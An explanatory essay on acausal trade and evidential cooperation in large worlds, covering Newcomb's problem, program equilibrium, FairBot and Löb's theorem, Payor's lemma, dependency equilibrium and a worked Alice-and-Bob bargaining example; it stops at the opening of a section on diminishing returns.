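# Acausal trade: how agents who cannot observe each other could strike a fair bargain

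## What a deal without contact is

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each agent benefits the other because each can predict or infer the other's choice, with no causal contact between them. They exchange no messages, payments or threats, and neither ever finds out whether the other delivered. The parties might be civilisations so far apart that light from one never reaches the other. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues for this kind of trade on the grounds that taking into account the values of beings elsewhere in a very large universe makes it more likely that they do the same for us. The subject belongs mostly to decision theory, the study of rational choice, but it also involves bargaining theory, the study of how parties split a gain, when more than one deal is possible.

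Ordinary trade depends on contact. A baker who takes the money and keeps the bread loses a customer and may end up in court. Without these consequences, each party seems to do best by keeping everything, whatever the other does. The argument for acausal trade starts from a case where that reasoning looks wrong.

### Two copies of the same program

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) opens with a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents with identical source code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other does. The sums below come from *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers.

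| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 each | Nothing for you, $1,001,000 for the other |
| You defect | $1,001,000 for you, nothing for the other | $1,000 each |

Defecting pays $1,000 more in either column. Game theorists call such an option dominant, and the textbook advice is to take it. If both players follow that advice, they get $1,000 each, when they could have had a million each by cooperating.

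Now suppose the players are two runs of one deterministic program with the same input. Both runs give the same output, so the two cells of the table where the players choose differently cannot occur. Whoever writes the code is in effect choosing between a million each and a thousand each. Neither run influences the other, and they agree for the same reason two pocket calculators both show 56 for 7 times 8.

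This is easy for the programmer, who causes both outputs. The disagreement is about what a player inside the game should do when she knows that she has a copy in another room and that nothing she does will reach it. Philosophers usually debate this using a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. A player faces two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed. Before she chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. She may now take the closed box alone, or both.

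Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. The choice cannot change whether the money is in the closed box. If q is the probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of q.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only the closed box, and would do the same with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

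The four possible payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma above, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box. Taking both boxes therefore corresponds to defecting against one's copy, and taking one box corresponds to cooperating. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. Oesterheld points out that no experiment will settle the question. When someone cooperates with an exact copy and collects the money, the causal theorist replies that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have paid more.

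Two newer theories also matter here. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in.

The twin and the predictor cases both involve a decision link, which is any dependence between two agents' choices, through similarity, prediction or proof, that makes one choice informative about the other. A convinced, standard causal theorist can accept that the link exists and still see no reason to act on it. For someone undecided, Treutlein mentions a possible wager in which even a small credence in EDT may be enough to take such links seriously.

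### Agents in separate rooms

Two identical programs have nothing to trade except cooperation itself. In a fuller sense of trade, the parties should want different things, and each may not know that the other exists. Stuart Armstrong's model of acausal trade has both features. He presented it in a 2017 series of posts, which Treutlein names as the most important earlier work.

There are N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability p_i and has a utility function u_i, a numerical score for how good each state of the world is by that agent's own standards. Each agent tries to maximize its own score and acts only in its own room, where it can accept a lower u_i to raise another agent's u_j. The agents never interact. They cannot be sure that the others exist, and they may not know N or what the others want. A trade is a pattern of concessions. For example, the agent in room 1 does something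 there that the agent in room 2 would value, and the agent in room 2, if there is one, does something there that the agent in room 1 values.

Armstrong deliberately sets some problems aside. He assumes that N is finite, although the real universe is likely infinite, because it is not at all clear how to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of world. (Treutlein also assumes finitely many agents. He thinks his conclusions would plausibly survive a solution to the problems of infinite ethics, and is more worried that real value systems may form a continuum.) Armstrong also doesn't address how one agent's utility compares with another's. He treats each u_i as a fixed set of numbers and counts a deal as fair when both parties' numbers rise by the same amount.

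The last exclusion concerns deals made before anyone exists. Suppose you maximise u_1 but could have been a maximiser of u_2. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which of the two she would be, might want a rule under which both agents help each other. Armstrong excludes such deals by assuming that you have no responsibility to raise u_2 just because you might have been its maximiser. He warns that dropping this assumption could change the subject radically, perhaps so much that everyone would maximise one utility function averaged over all possible agents. The restriction is substantial because updateless theorists choose from the kind of standpoint that Armstrong excludes.

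*"Fully" acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2019) points out that you will never interact with a copy of yourself in the next universe, but if the copy is literally in the next room, you will interact after you have both decided. Armstrong had devised a simple way of breaking acausal trade that works in the next-universe case but fails in the next-room case, so he proposed the label "fully" acausal for deals with no interaction afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a comment that the underlying phenomenon is the same in both cases and only the surroundings differ. The deals that matter below are all fully acausal.

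### Prediction or similarity

Mutual prediction is one way the agent in room 1 could come to believe that if it concedes, the agent in room 2 does too. Each agent has a model of the other, perhaps because each knows the other's source code, and each adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy in repeated games of copying the other player's previous move. The difficulty is that to decide, the first agent must work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do. This loop sometimes has a solution for programs that can read each other's code. If one agent can observe what the other does, only the other needs a model, which is roughly the position of the player in front of Newcomb's boxes.

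The other route to acausal trade relies on similarity between agents and is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Without simulating anyone, each agent reasons that others who think about such problems in much the same way will probably reach the same conclusion she does. In Oesterheld's example, you care only about reducing suffering, and very little of it is left in your world. Removing the rest would raise your utility by 1. The same effort could instead go towards a society full of art, science and happy lives, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art and interestingness lives in a world that already has plenty of both, but also a great deal of suffering that she could relieve while giving up little of what she values. If she thinks as you do, your decision to help her values is evidence that she helps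 yours.

Some writers reserve "acausal trade" for mutual prediction. Oesterheld counts cooperation through similarity as a special case of it, in which what the agents know implies the correlation directly, without any modelling. Treutlein thinks there is no principled distinction between the two, because similar agents are seldom identical or in identical situations. To say what your choice indicates about such an agent, you have to work out what a slightly different decision process would output in a slightly different position. The other agent is trying to work out the same about you, so each of you is again predicting the other. You cannot settle your beliefs about the other agent before you choose, because part of the choosing happens while you form those beliefs.

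This argument doesn't apply to exact copies, since a copy needs no model of itself to know that the other run will match. For all other agents it seems right, and it weakens the case that humans could use ECL. If ECL did avoid mutual modelling, it would be within human reach, as Oesterheld presents it; he notes that discussions of trade by mutual modelling usually concern only superintelligent AI systems. Treutlein likewise allows that humans might manage ECL but doubts that they could manage trade by simulation. If the two differ only in degree, however, some of the difficulty of simulation carries over to ECL. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft of Treutlein's work, connected this point with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans, and thought that writers on the subject had underplayed the point.

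### From Hofstadter to a bargaining model

The similarity argument is older than either name. A few philosophers had discussed it by 1981, but Douglas Hofstadter's *Scientific American* column *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983) made it widely known. Hofstadter used the word superrationality for the idea that agents who reason alike will make the same choice, and should take this into account when choosing. He tried a dilemma of this kind on twenty acquaintances, and most of them defected.

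The column also has an imaginary letter from a trillionaire, S. N. Platonia, to twenty people who cannot talk to one another. If exactly one of them asks for a billion dollars, that person gets it. If all twenty reach the same decision, whether to ask or to hold back, nobody gets anything. The superrational answer is for each to ask with probability 1/20, say by rolling a twenty-sided die, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one person asks. Superrational agents therefore share a way of choosing, but they can still act differently if it involves rolling a die.

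Oesterheld says the most extensive analysis he knows of is in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher called the idea subjunctive reciprocity and used it to justify apparently altruistic conduct between people. He also noticed that the argument can give you a reason to help someone who cannot help you. The book discusses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but Drescher did not connect it to subjunctive reciprocity, and he considered only cooperation between agents on Earth. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong then loosened the requirements. On their account, trading partners need not resemble each other, share any goals, or know that the other exists. Each agent only needs to give some probability to there being a partner whose choice depends on a prediction of what that agent will choose.

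Oesterheld made a connection with physics that Drescher had not made. On Earth, he argues, superrationality rarely matters because people can watch, reward and punish one another, which gives them better reasons to cooperate. In a vast universe or multiverse, most agents are beyond such influence, but there may be so many of them that even weak correlations add up. He called this idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers renamed it ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published his paper, still keeps a list of work on the topic, but it is not one of its current research priorities, according to CLR's *Overview*.

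Treutlein's study, first written in 2018 and heavily revised in 2023, contains the first formal game-theoretic model of ECL, which it sets up as a bargaining problem. This seems odd, since nobody in ECL bargains. His main defence is that the parties must still arrive at the same compromise, and that similar agents might all pick a rule based on plausible axioms. Others doubt that agents would get as far as needing a compromise. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not, so the correlation would be strongest between agents with the least to trade.

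### Wants, scales and defaults

Besides a link, a deal needs a suitable partner, and Oesterheld lists the requirements. She must care about states of the world and not only about her own acts or feelings, and she must care about what happens in places where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out what she values and have some power to bring it about. Everyone must also gain from the deal. The requirement that she care about distant places rules out the most candidates. If Alice only wants to eat ice cream herself, nobody in another universe can do anything for her. If she wants less suffering or more art, no matter where, someone in another universe can help bring that about as well as she can. Real people fall somewhere in between. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to charity, and infers that they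 care about distant events, but less than about nearby ones.

The mathematics stays manageable if the partners' utility functions are also additive across worlds, meaning that each is a sum of separate contributions, one from each world. What Bob does in his world then adds the same amount to Alice's utility whatever happens in hers. Treutlein admits that this assumption excludes some respectable values. Utility is not additive for someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings everywhere, or for someone who thinks a good loses its importance once there is enough of it anywhere in the multiverse.

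An agent's utility numbers represent its preferences, but the preferences don't fix the unit or the zero. If u = a·u′ + b, with a greater than zero, then u and u′ represent exactly the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings represent the same temperatures. If all of Bob's numbers are multiplied by 100, he will make the same choices as before. So a deal in which Alice gains 2 and Bob gains 1 isn't necessarily better for Alice than for Bob, and adding the two numbers is meaningless until someone has chosen a common scale and defended the choice. Armstrong's fair deal, with equal rises in u_i and u_j, depends on such a choice. If Bob's utility is restated in units a hundredth of the size, the same rule gives him a much smaller real gain. We can still compare gains on one agent's scale, for example by saying that one deal gives Bob twice the gain that another does. Below, "gains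 from trade" means each party's improvement over having no deal, measured on that party's own scale.

Some outcomes can be ranked without comparing scales. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which nobody can be made better off without making somebody worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a thousand dollars each is off the frontier, because both players would do better with a million each. A million each is on the frontier. So is the outcome in which one player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing, since any change would leave the first player with less. The frontier excludes wasteful outcomes but doesn't determine who should get what.

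Measuring an agent's gain from a deal also requires a baseline. Bargaining theory uses the disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if there is no deal. Subtracting the utility of that outcome from the utility of the deal removes the arbitrary zero of the agent's utility scale, but not its arbitrary unit. In a direct negotiation, the disagreement point is whatever happens when someone leaves the talks. Agents who never talk cannot leave, so their disagreement point has to be justified in some other way.

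### Alice and Bob

Treutlein adapts a small example from Armstrong. Alice and Bob live in different universes. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend any part of it in their own universe on either person's goals. Alice spends A units on her own goals and the remaining 10 − A on Bob's. Bob spends B units on Alice's goals and the remaining 5 − B on his own.

Alice's utility is the total spent on her goals in both worlds:

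A + B

Bob's utility has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resource adds less than the one before. It is the sum, over the two worlds, of the square root of twice what is spent on him there:

√(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B))

Producing x units of utility for Bob in one world takes x²/2 units of resource, so his first unit of utility takes 0.5, the second another 1.5, and the third another 2.5. The square root applies to each world separately, so Bob's first unit of utility in Alice's universe also takes only 0.5, however much he has already spent at home.

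Both utility functions are additive across worlds. For now, suppose that both people certainly exist and that each knows the other's resources and goals. If each is selfish, A is 10 and B is 0, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

Whether Alice should spend anything on Bob depends on four questions. First, are their choices linked, so that her generosity is evidence about his? (Treutlein formalizes this with the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium.) Second, are there gains, meaning a use of the fifteen units that is worth more than 10 to her and more than 3.16 to him? Third, if many uses qualify, how should two people who cannot discuss it divide the gains? Fourth, what default should they measure the gains against, since they never negotiated and the selfish outcome is only one candidate for what would have happened otherwise?

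## Deciding whether your choice tells you anything about theirs

Suppose Alice is certain that Bob will spend two of his five units on her goals. That alone gives her no reason to spend anything on his goals. If he will do it whatever she does, she gets the two units and can keep all ten of her own. She has a reason to give only if Bob is more likely to give when she gives than when she keeps everything, and the size of that difference matters.

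### How strong the link has to be

A prisoner's dilemma with small numbers makes the arithmetic easy. Both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let c be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, and suppose for now that c is the same whichever choice you make. An EDT agent compares two numbers:

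- cooperating: 3 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = 3c
- defecting: 2 × c + 5 × (1 − c) = 5 − 3c

Cooperating is better if 6c is more than 5, so c has to exceed 5/6, or about 83%. At 80%, defecting still has the higher expected payoff, 2.6 compared with 2.4.

A causal decision theory (CDT) agent never cooperates here, however large c is. She treats the other agent's choice as already fixed, just as she treats the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and defecting gets her 2 more whatever the other agent chooses.

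In real cases, c may differ between the two choices. Let p_C be the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and p_D the probability that he cooperates if you defect. For an EDT agent, cooperating is then worth 3p_C and defecting 2 + 3p_D, so cooperating is better if p_C − p_D is more than 2/3. If you are 95% sure that the other player will cooperate whatever you do, defecting is still better, because it is worth 4.85 and cooperating 2.85.

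The 2/3 is a loss divided by a gain. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 2 whatever the other player does, and his cooperation raises it by 3 whatever you do. In the million-dollar version above, the loss was $1,000 and the gain $1,000,000, so a gap of one in a thousand was enough. The rule works whenever losses and gains add up like this, which they do if the utility functions are additive across worlds.

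It therefore works for Alice and Bob, who need not do the same thing. For them, a "match" means that both take part or both stay out. In one possible deal, she spends 1 unit on his goals and he spends 2 on hers. Alice gives up 1 and receives 2, so she needs a gap of more than 1/2. Bob gives up √10 − √6 (about 0.71) and receives √2 (about 1.41), so he needs a gap of just over 1/2 as well.

### Reasoning alike

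The oldest argument that your choice tells you something about theirs is that you both reason in the same way. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later statement of the argument by J. V. Howard. In it, a player called Row expects the other player, Column, to reach the same decision because Column is as rational and well informed as he is, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum.

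The comparison with students is less helpful than it looks. Two good students agree because the sum has one right answer and both know how to find it, but causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether a one-shot dilemma has one right answer, and which it is. If Row learns that Column is as clever as he is, he still doesn't know which side Column takes. Hofstadter held that knowing about similar abilities should be enough, a view Barasz and colleagues call controversial, to say the least.

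Similarity is more useful if the players can measure it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies games in which each player submits a policy that can respond to a measure of the difference between the two policies. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, there are equilibria in which both players submit policies that cooperate with similar policies, and therefore with each other. If the measure meets a few intuitive requirements, the best such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is unique, and both players cooperate with the same probability. The result extends to other symmetric games with additive payoffs, where both players get the same utility. It doesn't cover Alice and Bob, who have different resources and returns. They also have nobody to measure their similarity, so each has to guess it.

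In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said that it is hard to tell how similar other people are to you when deciding whether your choice is evidence about theirs, even for a brother who had much the same upbringing. The question is much easier for computer programs, since having two copies of a program is quite normal.

### Predicting by simulation

An agent who is unlike her partner might still predict him. *Acausal Trade*, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, describes several ways to do so. She might know his mental architecture, simulate him, or work out analytically what he would do. In the most ambitious version, she knows only that he is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and a use for resources, and infers that he cooperates because mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. This last inference seems circular, because mutual cooperation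 is the best outcome the two can reach only if their choices have to match, and a powerful optimiser who follows CDT would deny that they do.

If Alice and Bob try to predict each other by simulation, they face the infinite regress that affects all mutual prediction. A faithful model of Bob includes his model of Alice, which includes her model of him, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

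Game theorists have studied a simplified version of this problem since the 1980s. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play on her behalf, and each program receives the other's source code as input. Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, which several people found independently, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and if either player had submitted a different program, the other player's program would have defected.

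This approach works only if the two programs' code is identical. If one has an extra space, or the same two clauses in the opposite order, both defect instead of cooperating. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but players who write their programs separately, possibly in different universes, have no realistic chance of producing the same one. Most later work tries to make cooperation depend on what the other program does rather than how it is written.

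Oesterheld's solution keeps the simulation but adds a way to end the loop. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move. Two such programs simulate each other in nested calls until one call cooperates unconditionally, and each earlier call then copies that move. The process ends with probability 1, and both programs cooperate.

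With the payoffs above, a program that always defects gets 5 against this one with probability ε and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2 + 3ε. This is less than the 3 from cooperating if ε is below 1/3. But a small ε makes the process slow, because the average number of nested calls is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 if ε is 1%. Filan thought this was wasteful. Oesterheld basically agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the calls.

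### Proving that the other cooperates

A program can also try to prove what the other will do. Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its logical system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

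When FairBot meets another FairBot, the two always cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This outcome is less obvious because each can cooperate only if it proves that the other does, which looks like the simulation loop again. Mutual defection would also be just as consistent as mutual cooperation. The two cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

For a formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, let □P mean "the system has a proof of P". Then □P → P means that if the system has a proof of P, P is true. Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P. A system that could prove □P → P for every P would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So a consistent system can prove □P → P only when it can prove P anyway, although one might expect a good system to prove it for every P.

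Let F be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and G the statement that the second does. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The second program cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so □F → G. In the same way, □G → F.
2. A proof of "F and G" would contain a proof of each, and by step 1 both would then be true. So □(F and G) → (F and G).
3. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the system proves "F and G".
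4. Each program searches through the possible proofs, finds this one, and cooperates.

Neither program runs the other. They can use different programming languages, and even different systems of logic, as long as both systems can prove everything that some suitable weaker system proves. Real programs cannot search forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result also holds for programs that check only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough. Oesterheld told Filan that Andrew Critch worked out a version of this in a later paper, where the two programs can have different limits.

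The four steps work whether or not cooperation is good for anyone, so the outcome depends on what the program searches for. A program that defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, will by the same argument defect against its twin. Filan compares the search to a self-fulfilling prophecy, where the designer has to pick the good prophecy.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway. Such a program has p_C and p_D both equal to 1, so the gap is zero and cooperating with it gains you nothing. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting them is wise. If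 someone who knows this literature submits an unconditional cooperator, it may be a test, with another program checking how you treated it.

Critch has since promoted a simpler route, through a lemma that James Payor found. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. The lemma is that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The bracketed part can be read as "if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does", which is a kind of trustworthiness. Each member of the group cooperates on finding a proof that the group is trustworthy in this sense. The whole proof is six lines long:

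1. x → (□x → x), since if x is true, anything implies it.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended, by line 1, to a proof of the bracketed part.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which contains the lemma, says that a proof of group cooperation takes about 18 lines if it starts by proving Löb's theorem.

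This is the background to Critch's view that distant parties would reach agreement through arguments rather than simulations. (He is more interested in norms among many civilisations than in trades between two.) Each further level of simulation means running another mind inside the last one, whereas an argument like Payor's covers all the levels of "she thinks that he thinks" at once. The program results partly support him, because the number of simulation rounds grows as ε shrinks, while the computation needed for the proof doesn't.

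But the argument is six lines long only for agents whose programs already have the right form. Checking whether a program has that form may take a great deal of work. Oesterheld, who likes the proof-based work, wonders which programs one can prove anything about in practice. Filan takes the proofs as a model for agents who merely have good beliefs about each other, and doesn't know whether something like Löb's theorem holds for such agents.

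Recent work addresses this gap between proof and belief. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from November 2025, points out that cooperation through Löb's theorem is very sensitive to the strength of the logic each party uses. An agent's choice between two logics can determine whether the parties cooperate, though intuitively it shouldn't matter if she thinks both are almost certainly sound. PrudentBot, for example, fails to cooperate with itself unless its second search uses a stronger logic than its first. The post finds Payor's lemma much easier to adapt to probabilities than Löb's theorem. A probabilistic version would let agents cooperate while uncertain about each other, but LessWrong's entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still treats it as a possibility.

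The approaches at least work together. Oesterheld describes a simple proof-based program that cooperates with his simulating one. The proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other does too". This is easy to prove about the simulating program, which either cooperates straight away or copies its opponent's choice.

But Alice cannot read Bob the way these programs can read each other. She would have to work out from general considerations what kind of reasoner he is, then prove or predict something about such a reasoner. The program results show that mutual prediction needn't be circular, but they don't establish the gap of 1/2 that she needs.

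### Beliefs that hold together

Treutlein wanted to define which patterns of behaviour make sense for agents who take such links seriously. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept, is unsuitable because it requires each player's action to be best given what the others do, and she treats their actions as independent of hers. If utilities are additive across worlds, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to be selfish (ignoring ties). Correlated equilibrium allows the players' actions to depend on one another, but each action is still evaluated by what the player would gain from changing it alone, ignoring what the change would indicate about the others.

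He therefore uses Spohn's dependency equilibrium, which he extends to players who are uncertain about each other and to actions that vary continuously. The equilibrium is a joint probability distribution s over everyone's actions, which represents the players' shared beliefs. Any action with positive probability under s must give the player who takes it at least as high a conditional expected utility as any of her other actions. Conditional expected utility accounts for what her action indicates about the others' actions.

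If everyone is certain to cooperate, your defecting has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined. The definition avoids this by treating s as the limit of a sequence of distributions that each give every action a positive probability. For the prisoner's dilemma above, let the probability of mutual cooperation be (n − 1)/n and that of mutual defection 1/n, and let n grow. At every step, your expected payoff is 3 if you cooperate and 2 if you defect. Mutual cooperation, the limit, is therefore a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, because every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

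Treutlein's main example has two types of player, who value different things. Each player's action affects everyone, including herself, as follows.

| Action | Utility to each player of her own type | Utility to each player of the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Be selfish | 3 | 0 |

In a game with two players, each knows her own type and thinks there is an even chance that the other shares it. Treutlein assumes that players of the same type always do the same thing. If the two types are also perfectly linked, either everyone cooperates or nobody does. Cooperating then gives a player 2 from her own action and 2 from the other player's, whatever his type, for a total of 4. Being selfish gives her 3 from her own action and another 3 from the other player's if he shares her type, for a total of 4.5 on average, so cooperating is worse for her even when the link is perfect.

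This is because the link also connects her with players of her own type, and she would rather they were selfish. By cooperating, she gives up 1. Half the time, the other player shares her type and she loses another 1 from his cooperation. The other half of the time, she gains 2. On average, cooperating changes her payoff by −1 − 0.5 + 1 = −0.5.

The result changes with more players. With m other players, cooperating is worth 2 + 2m and being selfish is worth 3 + 1.5m. The two are equal when m = 2, and cooperating is better when m is 3 or more. Treutlein describes ten players, but his printed totals, 22 for cooperating and 18 for being selfish, are for ten others. With nine others, the totals are 20 and 16.5, so cooperating is still better.

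A perfect link is a strong assumption. In the same example with a weaker link, let g be how much more likely each player of the other type is to cooperate if she does, and let h be the same figure for her own type. Her net gain from cooperating is gm − hm/2 − 1. If m is large, the 1 hardly matters, and she gains by cooperating if g is more than half of h. With a thousand others, if g is 1.5 percentage points and h is 2, her net gain is 4. This supports Oesterheld's claim that many weak correlations can add up. But if g is only half a point and h is still 2, she loses by cooperating however many players there are. DiGiovanni's model, in which agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, points to this danger.

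Treutlein also considers players whose choices are unrelated to the agent's, perhaps because they follow a different decision theory. If such players are equally common in every type and the total number of players is large, they make little difference, since they drop out of both the gains and the losses. But if she expects them to be more common among the types she would trade with, the effect in the model is the same as if she thought those types were rarer.

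### Many deals pass the test

Any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as the selfish Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proved this for two players, and Treutlein generalised it. Game theorists call this kind of result, which shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, a folk theorem.

To prove this, take any such deal and suppose each player believes that the others will keep to it if she does, but will act selfishly if she departs from it in any way. Departing then leaves her with no more than she would have had in the selfish equilibrium, which by assumption is no better for her than the deal. So keeping to the deal is best for each player, given what she believes her choice indicates about the others' choices.

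If Alice and Bob both act selfishly, she gets 10 and he gets about 3.16. If she gives 1 unit and he gives 2, they get 11 and 3.86. If she gives 1 and he gives 3, they get 12 and 3.41. If she gives 3 and he gives 3.5, they get 10.5 and 4.18. All three deals are dependency equilibria, and so is giving nothing. A link between their choices therefore makes a deal possible but doesn't determine which one. If Alice gives 1 unit hoping for 2 while Bob has the last deal in mind, each may see the other's plan as no deal at all. Treutlein therefore needs a bargaining model to select a deal, even though the agents never bargain.

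The proof assumes that everyone expects a departure from the deal to bring general selfishness, but doesn't explain why anyone should expect that. It also assumes that the players share beliefs. Treutlein uses this assumption as a starting point, but calls it too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings the players' beliefs into line. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Alice and Bob are linked, only that a sufficient link would be consistent with many deals.

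### Reasons to doubt the link

The most basic objection is still the causal theorist's, that Alice should give up her ten units only for the effects of doing so, not because her choice is evidence about what the other agent will do. The program results don't answer this objection, because when one program reads another, a player's choice of program affects what the other program does, so a causal theorist can willingly submit FairBot. In a fully acausal deal, neither agent reads the other's program, so a causal theorist in Alice's position would keep her ten units.

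Some people who think in causal terms disagree with her. Treutlein notes that some variants of CDT, including one of Spohn's, recommend cooperating with a copy. Spohn traces the dependence between two players to a common cause in their earlier interactions. Agents in separate universes have no such history, but Treutlein suggests treating the similarity of their decision procedures and situations as an abstract common cause. It is debatable whether that still counts as causation, and a standard causal theorist will say it doesn't.

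An agent might also back out at the last moment, once the other has committed. *Acausal Trade* replies that a good enough predictor would foresee this too. The reply also applies to similar reasoners, since a trick that occurs to Alice at the last moment will probably occur to someone who thinks as she does. It is weaker if the prediction is poor or the agents are only slightly similar, so the decision again depends on the size of the gap.

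Someone who accepts EDT can still doubt that anyone else's choice is correlated with hers. Very few people have thought about acausal trade, and those who have came to it through unusual circumstances, such as a particular book, an argument with a friend or a taste for paradoxes. Perhaps a person's conclusion depends so much on these accidents that it provides almost no evidence about what a stranger would conclude.

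The usual reply is that the universe is probably huge. Treutlein thinks it likely that some of its many civilisations contain agents very similar to humans. That surely helps with the accidents, because in a large enough universe somebody has read the same book and had the same argument. But agents who resemble Alice that closely will tend to share her values too, so she has little to trade with them. She needs agents who make decisions the way she does but want something else.

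A better reply is to make the decision simpler. The accidents may determine which argument moved her or how many units she has in mind, but they matter less to whether she would take part if similar agents would. This makes a small gap believable. A gap of 1/2 between two particular people is much harder to believe, so human cooperation of this kind would probably have to depend on many weak links.

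Another objection is that even if Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated, Alice's choice gives her no new evidence about Bob's. Suppose kind people tend to give, and kindness in one place is correlated with kindness in another. Alice already knows how kind she is. Once she takes this into account, she learns nothing more about Bob by giving, because her knowledge of her own motives screens off the evidence from her action. This argument is called the tickle defence, after the idea that an agent can feel a "tickle" inclining her to act and learn from it everything the act itself would reveal. Many philosophers have used it to argue that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT.

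Alice should indeed count only the dependence that remains after she has accounted for everything she knows about herself. A survey finding that generous people have generous relatives would not help her. But she can know her motives without knowing what she will decide. Someone who knows the sum entered into both of the pocket calculators mentioned earlier can still learn from one display what the other shows. If Alice and Bob get from motives to decisions in the same way, she can likewise learn about his decision from her own. This reply fails if she can foresee her decision with certainty before making it. The act then gives her no new information, and asking what would follow if she did otherwise means asking about an event to which she assigns zero probability. The limits in Spohn's definition settle that question by stipulation.

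Treutlein himself raises the last difficulty, which affects the whole procedure of this section. To use the threshold, Alice must know p_C and p_D before she decides, but he thinks that agents who are similar but not identical cannot separate these steps. The probabilities she arrives at may depend on how she has committed herself to respond to Bob. If she is set on giving only to those who would give in return, a similar agent would take that into account in deciding, so her commitment partly determines p_C. FairBot avoids this problem because its prediction and its choice come out of a single proof. No comparable result exists for people weighing up their similarity to strangers.

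People have to hold some beliefs about what others will do, including others like themselves, so he thinks it makes sense to improve those beliefs even without a theory of how to form them. He suggests both reasoning about what one's choice indicates and imagining the bargain the parties would strike if they could. Alice's estimate of the gap is therefore provisional, because she cannot say how likely Bob is to do his part until she has some idea which deal he would think he was in.

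## Finding where both sides gain: diminishing returns

Before Alice can guess which deal Bob has in mind, she needs to know which exchanges would leave them both better off. If there are none, they have no reason to trade, however closely their choices are linked.

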